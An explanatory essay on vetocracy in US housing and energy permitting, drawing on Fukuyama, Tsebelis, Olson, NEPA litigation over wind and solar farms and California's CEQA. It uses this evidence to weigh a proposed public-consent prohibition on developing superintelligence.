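# Vetocracy in housing and energy permitting, and what it implies for public consent to superintelligence

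## Vetocracy and the warning drawn from it for AI

Vetocracy is a political system in which so many actors can block a decision that little gets decided or built. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word to describe deadlock in Washington. Writers on housing and energy use it to explain why apartment blocks, wind farms and power lines take so long to win permission in the United States. Legislators designed environmental reviews and local hearings to give the public a voice, but critics say these procedures let small organized groups stop projects that most people want.

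The complaint about vetocracy matters for artificial intelligence because a large group of scientists and public figures wants governments to forbid superintelligence until the public agrees to it. Superintelligence means an AI system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a law would be a consent requirement, a rule that an activity may not proceed until a named public has agreed to it. If consent requirements for housing came to let a few objectors block apartment buildings, a consent requirement for superintelligence might let a few objectors block that too.

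### Fukuyama's term

Fukuyama's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay in The American Interest, defines vetocracy as the process by which American checks and balances make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult". Because the definition refers to majorities, a system that stops something most voters oppose does not count as a vetocracy under it, however many people helped stop it.

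The Constitution's checks are much older than the deadlock, so they could not explain it alone. Fukuyama attributed the change to polarized parties and the growth of organized interests. The number of registered lobbying firms in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to 2,500 ten years later. He contrasted the American system with Britain's, where the House of Commons approves or rejects the whole budget in a single vote, usually within a week or two of seeing it. An American budget spends months in committees, and each committee gives lobbyists another chance to influence it.

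*Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (2016), also in The American Interest, applies the idea to local projects. A new bridge or port serves the public at large but hurts particular groups, and American procedure gives many of those groups an effective veto even though they are a small part of the population. One example is the port of Oakland, California, which planned in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. The project needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Environmental Protection Agency and several other federal and state bodies. Opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud, and the final plan was not ready until 1994. Rotterdam deepened its harbour at about the same time and far faster. The comparison covers only two ports, though, and the legal scholar Robert Kagan had picked Oakland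 to illustrate what he disliked about American litigation.

Other writers have applied the word more broadly. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, extends it to federal agencies, state legislatures and town governments, arguing that Fukuyama applies it too narrowly. Rinehart (2025), in *Eight Pathways to Overcome Vetocracy and Unlock Abundance*, lists its symptoms as long delays in routine processes, overlapping jurisdictions that each require an approval, and political actors who use permitting to slow development. Fukuyama's own later list of veto holders, in *Why American Governments Can’t Get Things Done*, includes corporations, labour unions, homeowners and nonprofit organizations. The word now covers both a Senate minority and a neighbour who can sue, though they have little in common beyond the power to block a decision.

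### Veto players, veto points and the default

Political science has a more precise concept, the veto player, which Tsebelis (1995) defined in *Decision Making in Political Systems* as an individual or collective actor who must agree before policy can change. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. In the United States, the President, the House and the Senate are veto players for ordinary legislation. In Britain, a government with a disciplined majority is the only veto player.

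The main result is that adding a veto player never enlarges the set of possible changes. Let Wᵢ be the set of policies that veto player i prefers to the status quo. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it, so the possible changes are those in the overlap W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ, which Tsebelis calls the winset of the status quo. With one more player, the overlap becomes W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ ∩ Wₙ₊₁, which cannot contain any policy that the old overlap lacked. The winset stays the same if the new player prefers every policy in it to the status quo; otherwise it shrinks.

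So the number of veto players is not all that matters. Tsebelis also shows that the overlap tends to shrink as the players' preferences move apart, and that it can grow when the players are groups voting by majority rather than individuals. Three individuals may have no change they all prefer, even when three committees with the same average views do, because different majorities can form within each committee. An electorate voting in a referendum is also a group of this kind.

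A veto point is a stage in a procedure at which a person, body or court can stop or delay a proposal, whereas a veto player is someone whose agreement the proposal needs. A neighbour who sues over an apartment block is not a veto player, since the block does not need her agreement and a judge may well rule against her. But her lawsuit is a veto point, and the developer can lose the loan while waiting two years for the ruling. Most of the argument about permitting concerns people in the neighbour's position.

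Both concepts depend on the default, which is what happens if nobody decides. Tsebelis wrote mostly of the status quo but noted that "default solution" would be the more general term. By default, a building that needs a permit doesn't get built, while AI research that no law forbids goes ahead. Veto players protect the default whatever it is, so a Congress that can pass almost nothing would struggle to ban superintelligence and, if it did, would struggle to lift the ban.

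In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) declined to call stability good or bad. People who dislike the status quo want a system that can change it quickly, and he gave the French old regime and South Africa under minority rule as cases where they were right to. But a group that has just won civil rights wants a system that cannot quickly take them away. "Vetocracy" is a pejorative term, so anyone who applies it to a prohibition on superintelligence has already assumed something about how bad the prohibition would be.

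### The arithmetic of many approvals

Suppose that ten independent bodies must each approve a proposal, and that each approves 90% of what it sees. About 35% of proposals (0.9^10) would get all ten approvals, so most would fail even though none of the bodies is hostile to building. With twenty bodies, the share falls to 12%. For half of all proposals to get through ten bodies, each body would have to approve a little over 93% of what it sees.

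The calculation goes back to *Implementation*, a book by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky on another Oakland project. In the late 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, set out to create jobs for unemployed minority residents by building a hangar and terminal at the airport. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that the project was funded, local leaders seemed supportive and conflict looked minimal, yet after several years almost nothing had been done. Several dozen agencies were involved, and they mostly had to sign off one after another. According to the 2016 American Interest essay, the approvals alone would have taken four and a half years even if everything had gone well. Contemporary Thinkers' page on the book summarizes its general finding, that the chance of success falls sharply as the number of clearances grows, even under near-ideal conditions.

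The case is awkward for anyone who blames vetocracy on selfish objectors, because Oakland's airport had hardly any.

The arithmetic also assumes that every refusal is final and that the bodies decide independently, but real applicants can often get around both constraints. If each body grants one rehearing, with the same 90% chance of approval, then 99% of proposals clear each stage and about 90% clear all ten. If all ten bodies would refuse the same bad proposals and approve the same good ones, 90% survive; if officials bundle the ten decisions into two, 81% do. Whether refusals are final therefore matters more than how many bodies can refuse. Applicants who persist and bargain do much better than 35%, though every rehearing takes time, so some of the refusals in the simple model become delays in practice.

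Public participation also doesn't have to involve many separate approvals. According to the 2016 essay, a single authority in Germany usually completes the environmental review in about six months and grants or denies the whole application in one decision. The public takes part early, while developers are still shaping the project, and the right to sue afterwards is narrow. Berlin's new airport was still delayed for years, which Fukuyama attributes to ordinary politics.

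### The procedures

In American housing and energy, the veto points come mostly from environmental review, zoning hearings and discretionary approvals, and one apartment block can face all three. Environmental review requires an agency to study a project's likely effects and publish the study before approving the project. The federal version comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025) treats NEPA as the centrepiece of federal environmental permitting and a significant reason why American infrastructure is slow and expensive to build. Federal actions with significant effects need an environmental impact statement, the longest form of review, while those with lesser effects get a shorter environmental assessment. In 2016 Fukuyama put the yearly total at about 350 statements and 50,000 assessments. *Using AI in NEPA Review*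 (Saren) explains that the law requires agencies to take a "hard look" at the consequences but does not mandate a particular result. Opponents who go to court therefore attack the quality of the study rather than the decision itself. A zoning hearing is a public meeting where a local board takes comments before deciding whether to allow a building that local land-use rules do not already permit. A discretionary approval is a permit that officials may refuse on judgment, usually after such a hearing, unlike a permit they must grant if the plans meet written rules.

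### Who uses the power to refuse

Hearings are open to everyone, but few people attend. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which is that small groups with much at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose an apartment block would cost each of 20 neighbours $10,000 in lost view and parking, or $200,000 in all, but save 10,000 renters across the city $50 each, or $500,000 in all. By that measure, the city should build it. If either side must pay $5,000 to hire a lawyer, any one of the neighbours would gain by paying the whole fee alone, so somebody probably will. No renter would pay $5,000 to save $50. The renters could split the fee at 50 cents each, but if the block is built, each of them saves $50 whether or not they contributed, so each has a reason to leave the fee to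 the others.

Olson wrote that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or something compels or rewards them individually. Ostrom, a political scientist who spent much of her career on how groups manage shared resources, records in her chapter that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Econlib reads Olson more mildly, as claiming that organizers of large groups have to find some way to reward people for joining, not that such groups must fail. Unions and mass-membership associations have found ways. A tenants' movement could too, and the theory predicts only that it will have a harder time than the homeowners' association.

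Fukuyama draws on Olson to argue that the groups contending for influence are unrepresentative, because they stand for the best organized and usually the richest parts of society. In permitting, these groups are organized incumbents, meaning people or firms who benefit from the status quo and are organized enough to defend it, such as homeowners' groups or existing power producers. But Fukuyama also concedes in the 2013 essay that a self-interested group may be right. An industry that a bad regulation would ruin is entitled to complain about it, and so are twenty neighbours who object to a new building. They are too few to speak for the city, but they may still be right about the building.

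The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or many, and matched each of the four combinations with a different kind of politics.

| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight it out, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: the few resist, and change needs a champion who can rouse the many, as with limits on factory pollution |
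| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the few get their way quietly, as with price supports for sugar | Majoritarian politics: neither side organizes much and general opinion decides, as with old-age pensions |

Permitting, as its critics describe it, belongs in the top right cell. A power line crosses a few dozen properties and undercuts a few rival generators, while millions of customers each save a little. Real projects fit less neatly because the developer also has a lot at stake and can hire lawyers too, so many housing fights are closer to the top left. Superintelligence may not belong in either cell, since a handful of companies would collect much of the early gain while the risks would spread over everybody.

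### The Statement on Superintelligence

The clearest call for a consent requirement on AI is the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two things exist: "strong public buy-in", and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

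Each of these is a release condition, meaning an event that ends a prohibition, such as an agency's finding, a popular vote or a new law. The Statement requires both of its conditions to hold, so either the scientists or the public could keep the ban in place even if the other group were satisfied. Development now goes ahead unless someone stops it, but under the Statement it would stay forbidden unless enough people agreed to lift the ban.

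Some signatories resist the word "ban". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the institute, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition well enough but leaves out public buy-in, which the public could withhold even from a system that every expert thought safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, comes closer to the buy-in condition when he complains in the same release that AI developers have never asked humanity whether it agrees.

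The Statement names no agency, electorate or threshold for certifying either condition. That is normal for a one-sentence text, but the gap matters a great deal here because the number of veto players depends on how it is filled. If "strong public buy-in" meant one national referendum, the rule would add one collective veto player. If it meant separate approval by fifty states, each deciding independently with a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimous approval would be about one in two hundred.

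### The warning, premise by premise

Put together from the permitting literature, the warning about such a rule runs as follows.

1. Consent procedures multiply veto points. Every new right to comment, to hold a hearing or to sue adds a stage at which someone can stop or delay a proposal.
2. Organized incumbents use those veto points more than the general public does.
3. Refusals persist, even after the reasons for them have gone or a majority has come to want the project.
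4. A consent rule for superintelligence would behave in the same way.

If all four hold, a minority would keep the prohibition in place even after the public had agreed, which is when it was meant to end.

Federal environmental review of wind, solar and transmission projects is the main test of whether consent procedures multiply veto points and whether the added points cause the delay. A second test is California's environmental law, which objectors have used against new housing. In *An "Abundance" of Questions* (2026), the Environmental Law Institute questioned whether permitting reform is the key to the energy transition. If wind farms are delayed mainly by a lack of finance or grid connections, cutting back the reviews will not help much.

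The evidence on incumbents comes from records of who speaks at housing hearings, local decisions on wind and solar farms in England and the United States, and a popular vote in Maine. Votes matter here because they separate the power to refuse from the small group that turns up at hearings to use it. If a large electorate refused projects as often as planning boards do, that would count against Olson's explanation.

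Given the arithmetic, the question to examine is whether refusals last, which requires cases with long histories. Two sources of such cases are Swiss energy votes and the rules that make nuclear plants and waste sites depend on public consent. The premise could survive a later government or electorate reversing one refusal, but not a regular pattern of reversals.

No country has yet used a consent rule for superintelligence, so there is no track record to test the last premise against. The evidence for it comes from the comparison with permitting and from the proposals' terms on who must agree, by what vote, and what happens in the meantime.

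## Federal environmental review of wind, solar and transmission projects

A wind farm on private land may need no federal environmental review, because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies only when a federal agency has to act on a project, such as by leasing it public land, lending it money or granting it a permit. The evidence on NEPA lawsuits and delay comes from projects that needed such federal action.

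### One wind farm from application to operation

*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institution Resources for the Future, traces the history of Tule Wind, a 186-megawatt wind farm in southern California. The developer wanted to build on federal land managed by the Bureau of Land Management and filed an amended application in December 2007. The project needed a right-of-way across that land, which triggered federal environmental review.

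The agency next decides how thorough the review must be. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) describes a level lighter than the environmental assessment and the full impact statement, called the categorical exclusion. It is a short document certifying that a type of action rarely does harm and needs no study. An assessment ends with either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare the full statement. Tule Wind went through a full impact statement review.

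To prepare a full environmental impact statement, the agency announces its plans and asks the public what it should study. It then publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, takes comments on the draft, and answers them in a final version. The review ends with a record of decision, in which the agency states its choice. The Bureau issued the record for Tule Wind in December 2011, four years after the application, and granted the right-of-way the following April.

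This process does not require the public's consent, but opponents who think the study fell short can sue. In March 2013 two local groups, Protect Our Communities Foundation and Backcountry Against Dumps, sued the Bureau under NEPA and two laws that protect birds. A district judge rejected all their claims a year later, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in June 2016. Over the following months the Bureau cleared the developer to start work, and the wind farm began operating in January 2018.

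The process took about ten years. Review took 48 months, another 15 passed before the lawsuit, the case lasted 39, and the wind farm began operating 19 months after the final ruling. Fraas and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether the appeal delayed the project. When the developer asked for more time in 2014, it cited the lawsuit, but also a grid connection agreement that needed amending, the lack of a contract to sell its power, and a problem with title insurance.

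A second phase of the wind farm was planned for the reservation of the Ewiiaapaayp Band of Kumeyaay Indians, who themselves applied for approval of the lease. This required a separate decision from the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which approved the lease in December 2013. Protect Our Communities sued again, and its suit finally failed in September 2019. Opponents had by then lost all four rulings in the two lawsuits over the wind farm. At the end of 2023, the developers still had not started building the second phase.

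### How often opponents sue

Researchers disagree about whether such lawsuits are common. Bennon and Wilson used a list of impact statements published by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. They searched legal databases for suits against all 355 transport and energy projects on the list that had published a final statement between 2010 and mid-2018. They found suits against 100 of the projects, or 28%, and 89 of those involved a NEPA claim. The rate was 64% for solar projects, 38% for wind and 31% for transmission lines.

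John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in a 2020 article that about one NEPA decision in 450 is challenged in federal court, and they concluded that the burden of litigation may be overstated. David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, using their own database of cases, called a NEPA lawsuit "a rare event".

These results are compatible because the researchers divided by different totals. In a hypothetical year, agencies make 45,000 NEPA decisions and opponents file 100 lawsuits, one for every 450 decisions. If 150 of the decisions rest on a full impact statement and 30 of the lawsuits concern those, opponents have sued over 20% of the impact statements but only one in 640 of the other decisions. These numbers are invented but realistic. Agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA lawsuits a year between 2001 and 2013, and they completed between 120 and 167 impact statements a year in the 2010s.

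| Decisions or projects counted | Share that opponents challenged |
|---|---|
| All NEPA decisions (Ruple and Race) | about 0.2% |
| Wind, solar and geothermal plants with an environmental assessment (Fraas and colleagues) | 3 of 41, or 7% |
| All impact statements (Adelman and Glicksman) | about 20% |
| Transport and energy projects with an impact statement (Bennon and Wilson) | 100 of 355, or 28% |
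| Transmission lines among these | 13 of 42, or 31% |
| Wind projects among these | 5 of 13, or 38% |
| Solar projects among these | 14 of 22, or 64% |

One in 450 is a reasonable estimate of how often NEPA decisions lead to lawsuits against the government. It is little help to someone planning a solar farm on public land, because about 95% of the decisions counted, and perhaps as many as 99%, are categorical exclusions, in which an agency certified that a full review was unnecessary. The higher rates matter more for the argument about vetocracy, which concerns large projects that some people want and others oppose.

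The wind rate is based on only 13 projects, so one more lawsuit would have raised it by eight percentage points. Fraas and colleagues counted solar plants of more than 20 megawatts over a longer period, 2009 to 2023, and found challenges to 12 of the 32 projects with an impact statement, or 38%. The solar rates probably differ because a burst of lawsuits around 2011 weighs more heavily in the shorter period. Neither study covers solar farms on private land that needed no federal approval, so neither shows how often opponents sue over solar farms in general.

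### What the lawsuits did

Fraas and colleagues found that opponents had sued over the 12 solar projects and over 8 of 16 wind projects with an impact statement. Agencies and developers won 18 of the 22 solar cases and 9 of the 11 wind cases in federal court. District courts typically took about a year to decide, and an appeal added at least two more years.

Searchlight Wind, a 200-megawatt project in Nevada, is the clearest case of a lawsuit that stopped construction. The Bureau of Land Management approved it in March 2013, and local and regional groups sued in April. In February 2015 a judge sent the decision, the impact statement and a separate opinion on endangered species back to the Bureau for further explanation. That October the judge ordered the Bureau to redo all three because their analysis had gaps, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order a year later. The Bureau could still have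 fixed the study and approved the project again, but it closed the application in April 2017, four years after the first approval.

The Whistling Ridge project in Washington state failed even though its opponents lost most of their cases. The governor approved it in March 2012 on the condition that construction start within ten years. Two local groups sued the county, the state and the federal agency responsible for the grid connection. They won only a procedural point against the county, and their last federal appeal failed in July 2018. The developers asked for an extension in 2023, arguing that "no project facing fierce, multi-year litigation can secure financing". The state refused and ended the project in July 2024. The developers' argument is plausible for the years in court, but they still had more than three and a half years between the last ruling and the deadline. The project had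 also gone through a reorganization and a sale.

Fraas and colleagues report that lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three projects and significantly delayed six more. Their case histories describe four projects that ended, probably because Whistling Ridge was still pending when their data ended in December 2023. Two of the four were solar farms in California. At Imperial Valley, the Quechan Tribe won an order halting the project, and a new owner moved it to nearby farmland and changed the technology. At Calico, the developer blamed market conditions, although continued opposition from environmental groups may have contributed. So the lawsuits rarely stopped a project by themselves.

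Projects that opponents took to court began operating 41.2 months after federal approval on average, compared with 40.9 months for the rest. These similar averages are weak evidence that lawsuits don't matter, because they combine opposite results for wind and solar. Challenged wind projects took about 16 months longer than unchallenged ones, while challenged solar projects were about 15 months faster. The solar result probably reflects a deadline rather than the lawsuits, since many of the challenged solar farms had to start building by September 2011 to qualify for federal loan guarantees. The averages also leave out projects that never opened, and Fraas and colleagues say their sample is too small for a meaningful statistical test.

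A lawsuit doesn't stop construction unless a judge orders a halt. Construction of Ocotillo Express, another Californian wind farm, began five days after the project's approval in May 2012, and the farm was operating by December. The last of three lawsuits against it was still in the courts four years later. A lawsuit may therefore cause no delay if the developer can find the money to build while it is pending, but it can delay a project by years if lenders want to wait for the ruling.

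### Who sued

Most of the plaintiffs were regional or local environmental groups and Native American tribes. They brought 13 of the 22 solar cases without any national organization. National groups such as the Sierra Club and Defenders of Wildlife joined local ones in another five and sued alone in the remaining four. Regional or local groups brought 14 of the 15 wind cases, and the Quechan Tribe brought the other.

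"Organized incumbents" only partly describes these plaintiffs. They wanted the land to stay as it was, and they were small groups with strong feelings about a particular place, as Olson's theory predicts. One local group, La Cuna de Aztlan Sacred Sites Protection Circle, joined with Californians for Renewable Energy to challenge six solar projects in one complaint. But none of the named plaintiffs was a power company protecting its plants from competition, and homeowners rarely appear. Fraas and colleagues single out one case, over Coggon Solar in Iowa, as literally a "NIMBY" (not in my back yard) challenge, because the plaintiffs were a neighbouring family. Tribes suing over places they consider sacred also fit poorly with the groups Fukuyama describes, which are usually the richest in society.

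Labour unions are harder to classify. California Unions for Reliable Energy sued over the Genesis solar farm's use of water. The Laborers' International Union challenged two projects under California's own environmental law, including the Casa Diablo IV geothermal plant. Bennon and Wilson cite earlier research on large public works, which found that groups used environmental negotiations as leverage for unrelated demands. The unions may have done the same in these cases, but the case histories don't establish it. At Casa Diablo, an appeals court agreed with the union that officials had not properly explained why they rejected a method of detecting and repairing leaks. The case delayed the plant by about seven years.

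Some objections also proved justified. Groups sued over the Ivanpah solar plant's effects on wildlife, including harm to the desert tortoise. Judges rejected their claims, but in April 2011 the Bureau briefly halted work because it had underestimated the number of tortoises on the site by a factor of four. Adelman and Glicksman found that environmental plaintiffs won substantially more often than other plaintiffs in NEPA cases generally, and took this as a sign that they sued on the merits rather than merely to cause delay. This evidence is suggestive, but a group that wants delay may also be good at picking cases it can win.

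### The threat of a lawsuit

Counting lawsuits may miss much of their effect. Bennon and Wilson argue that judges usually defer to an agency's conclusions but examine much more closely whether it left something out. Opponents therefore search for an effect or an alternative that the agency has not studied, and the agency tries to study everything first, which officials call "litigation-proofing". In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages long. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. Federal guidance has set a limit of 150 pages since 1978, or 300 for unusually complex projects.

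Even a developer that keeps winning in court can make concessions to avoid further suits. Opponents of the Panoche Valley solar farm in California lost case after case, but in 2017 the developer, ConEdison, agreed to make the project 900 acres smaller. A company official explained that the groups were still pursuing cases they could appeal, which could have slowed or killed the project.

The projects that opponents sue over most do not have the longest reviews, which suggests that litigation-proofing is not the main cause of long reviews. In the Council on Environmental Quality's data for 2010 to 2018, reviews averaged 2.4 years for solar projects, about 3.6 years for wind and 3.8 years for transmission. Reviews of new highways averaged 9.6 years, though opponents sued over only 26% of those projects. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private energy developers, who have their own money at stake,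 prefer to finish the review quickly and risk losing in court, while public highway agencies can keep revising. If so, litigation-proofing explains more of the delay to highways than to solar farms.

The Department of Energy's environmental impact statements from 2003 to 2012 took 33 months on average, and its environmental assessments took 13. These averages predate the deadlines Congress introduced in 2023, so they cannot show whether reviews have become faster since. AP's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* (2025) gives a figure of nearly five years, from a study it does not name. That figure covers environmental reviews generally, so it does not establish the usual time for wind or solar.

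A faster review can move the dispute into court. In 2010 the Department of the Interior fast-tracked 14 solar, seven wind and three geothermal projects so they could qualify for stimulus money. Opponents sued over ten fast-track solar projects and three wind projects, and many complained that the rushed studies were inadequate. The lawsuits then nearly stopped. Fraas and colleagues say they found none against the Bureau of Land Management's reviews after early 2014, although their appendix lists one from that December. They suggest that opponents had learned that they usually lost, and that the Bureau and developers had learned to consult earlier and choose less sensitive sites. If so, the threat of lawsuits may have improved some projects as well as delaying others.

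The data omit projects that developers never proposed because they feared a lawsuit. Agencies completed 1,776 impact statements in 1976 and 577 in 1984, compared with fewer than 170 a year in the 2010s. Deterrence may explain some of that decline, but agencies also learned to design projects that fell below the threshold for a full statement. In states with strict environmental laws of their own, projects were less likely to be cancelled once they had a federal impact statement. Bennon and Wilson suggest that public sponsors in those states may bring forward only projects with very strong political support, which would fit deterrence but doesn't show how many projects were lost. Some would-be applicants probably moved to private land, as Imperial Valley's new owner did, so their power plants may have been built anyway.

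The evidence on transmission lines is thinner still. Fraas and colleagues studied only power plants, so there is no matching set of case histories for transmission. Bennon and Wilson found that 31% of the transmission projects in their data were still in development in 2022, at least four years after their final statements. They could not separate the effect of lawsuits from the effects of financing, local rules and construction.

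### The law since 2023

Congress tried to shorten reviews through the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which requires agencies to complete an impact statement within two years and an environmental assessment within one. Agencies can still extend these deadlines in cooperation with the applicant (Heins 2025, *House Passes SPEED Act, Advancing Federal Permitting Reform*). The Act also lets a developer sue an agency that misses a deadline. Supporters of further reform soon argued that these changes were not enough. In a memo, House committee staff complained that opponents were still using NEPA as a weapon to delay energy projects (Morales 2025, *House Committee Advances SPEED Act*).

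The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway in Utah. The Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference over what to study and in how much detail. This weakens claims that a study left something out, which are the kind that encourage litigation-proofing. The lawsuits counted by Bennon and Wilson and by Fraas and colleagues all began before the ruling, so their figures may overstate the risk developers face now.

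The House went further in December 2025, when it passed the SPEED Act 221 to 196. According to Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House*, the bill would generally give opponents 150 days to sue, and if the agency had taken public comments, only people who had submitted a detailed comment could sue. A judge who found a NEPA violation could only send the study back to the agency, which would have 180 days to correct it while the approval stayed in force.

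The 150-day limit for filing suit would probably change little for wind and solar. In at least 22 of the 27 federal suits that Fraas and colleagues examined, opponents filed within 120 days of the agency's decision. The limit on what judges can order might matter more. It could have let Searchlight's approval stand while the Bureau fixed the NEPA defects in its study, although the judge had also rejected the opinion on endangered species.

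The Senate did not pass the SPEED Act in that form. After the midterm elections of November 2026, it voted 62 to 33 for a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and sent it to the House. KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* describes the House's earlier bill as more limited and friendlier to industry. Clean energy and fossil fuel developers supported the Senate's bill, while many environmental organizations said it would make projects harder for communities to challenge.

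While Congress debated the SPEED Act, the Trump administration was blocking renewable energy projects. Opponents of the bill complained that the administration was shutting down wind and solar projects, and AP reports that it had moved to block an offshore wind farm in Maryland. A late amendment allowed the administration to keep blocking some offshore wind projects, and the American Clean Power Association, which represents wind developers, withdrew its support for the bill. One House member objected in the Congressional Record that the amendment let any president decide which projects would benefit from the reform.

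An elected president can refuse a wind farm without any help from a local group, which is a different problem from the one critics of vetocracy usually describe. Making lawsuits harder to bring does not prevent such refusals and could make them harder to challenge. A president's refusal may be easier to reverse than a lapsed permit, since the next president can take a different view, but the next president can then reverse an approval just as easily. County restrictions on wind and solar are another obstacle outside NEPA.

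The Senate's bill would restrict a president's ability to discriminate among energy sources, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects*. That could stop the Trump administration from blocking renewables, and a later Democratic president from revoking permission for oil and gas pipelines. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat who opposed the bill, accepted that it might help renewable energy. But according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*, he was concerned that Trump would keep blocking wind projects anyway.

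## California's environmental review law and new housing

Apartment buildings in California seldom need federal approval, so the National Environmental Policy Act rarely applies to them. The state has its own version, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970. Critics blame CEQA for much of the state's housing shortage, and in 2025 the legislature exempted most new housing in cities from it. The law's history shows both who uses a veto point and whether a government can remove one.

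### From public works to private housing

CEQA clearly covered the government's own projects, such as a new road, but at first it was unclear whether it also covered private building. In September 1972 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* that it covered private projects that need a government permit, lease or other entitlement. The case concerned condominiums that a private company wanted to build near the Mammoth ski resort, and Mono County's only role had been to give permission. Mosk wrote the majority opinion. One likely reason for the ruling is that CEQA closely resembled the federal act, which already required agencies to study private activities that they licensed.

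A private building comes under CEQA through its permit, and only if that permit is discretionary. If officials must approve any plans that meet written rules, a study could not change their decision, so CEQA does not require one. A city therefore has a good deal of control over how much of its housing needs review. San Francisco's charter makes every approval discretionary, according to *Examining Entitlement in California to Inform Policy and Process* (O'Neill-Hutson, Biber and colleagues, 2022), a study for the state's Air Resources Board. Even a building that meets every zoning rule there can need environmental review.

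Many projects qualify for an exemption or can rely on an earlier study of the area. Others get a mitigated negative declaration, a finding that the project will do no significant harm once the developer makes certain changes. The fullest review is an environmental impact report, the state's equivalent of the federal impact statement. *In the Name of the Environment Part III* (Hernandez, 2023) explains that CEQA goes further than the federal law by requiring an agency to reduce significant harm as far as is feasible. The agency can accept the harm that remains only if it finds that benefits such as affordable housing outweigh it.

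Almost anyone can sue under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), including newly formed groups that don't name their members. Jennifer Hernandez, a land use lawyer at Holland & Knight, wants to end anonymous suits and require plaintiffs to show that they are trying to protect the environment. The California Native Plant Society replies in *CEQA Is a Scapegoat for California's Housing Crisis* that enforcement depends on the public, because government agencies don't typically step in when a project breaks the law.

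When a plaintiff wins, the court usually cancels the approval until the agency corrects its study. The agency can then approve the same building again. A losing suit can hold up a project nearly as effectively because, as in federal cases, lenders may wait for the ruling. Hernandez argues that CEQA plaintiffs therefore don't need to persuade a judge to halt construction. She describes a Berkeley family whose plans for one house had the support of the adjacent neighbours, the planning commission and the city council. The family won in court after eleven years, but by then they had raised their children elsewhere, and they never built the house.

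### People's Park

The University of California wanted to build housing for students and low-income people at People's Park in Berkeley, a site famous for political protest. In September 2021 its governing board, the Regents, certified an environmental impact report covering the project and a long-range plan for the campus, according to JD Supra. Two local groups sued. CBS News' *California Supreme Court ruling to allow UC Berkeley student housing* (2024) reports that opponents said the university had better places to build and that the park was a rare green space in one of Berkeley's densest neighbourhoods. As in a federal case, the groups had to challenge the report rather than the decision to build.

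The trial court ruled against them (CEQA Developments, *It ain't over 'til it's over*, 2024, a law blog post). In February 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It rejected several of their arguments, including a claim that the university should have studied a limit on enrolment (summarized in Justia's *Make UC a Good Neighbor v. Regents of University of California*). But it agreed that the report should have assessed the noise of student parties in nearby neighbourhoods, and that the university had not justified its failure to consider other sites. The ruling treated the expected behaviour of future residents as an environmental effect, an argument that opponents of almost any apartment block could have used.

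Governor Gavin Newsom promised to change the law, and the state's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. On 7 September 2023, the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1307, which took effect immediately. The court later noted that, under the bill, noise from residents and their guests is not a significant environmental effect of a residential project. It ruled unanimously for the university on 6 June 2024. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court clears the way for Berkeley student housing at People's Park* (2024) attributes the decision largely to the new law. The law also meant that the university did not have to consider other sites, according to Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Upholds EIR for UC Berkeley Housing Development*.

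The legislature overrode the appeal court within seven months, but the university needed another nine months to win its case. The final ruling came 33 months after the Regents' decision. Few developers could expect as much help as the university, which is a state institution and had the governor's public support.

### How many projects opponents sue

Critics of CEQA quote Hernandez's figures more than any others. Anyone who files a CEQA suit must send a copy to the state attorney general, so three times her team has requested every petition from a three-year period and sorted them by type. For 2019 to 2021, the team found 512 suits, of which 198, or 39%, challenged housing. The suits filed in 2020 alone challenged nearly 48,000 approved homes, just under half the number California builds in a year.

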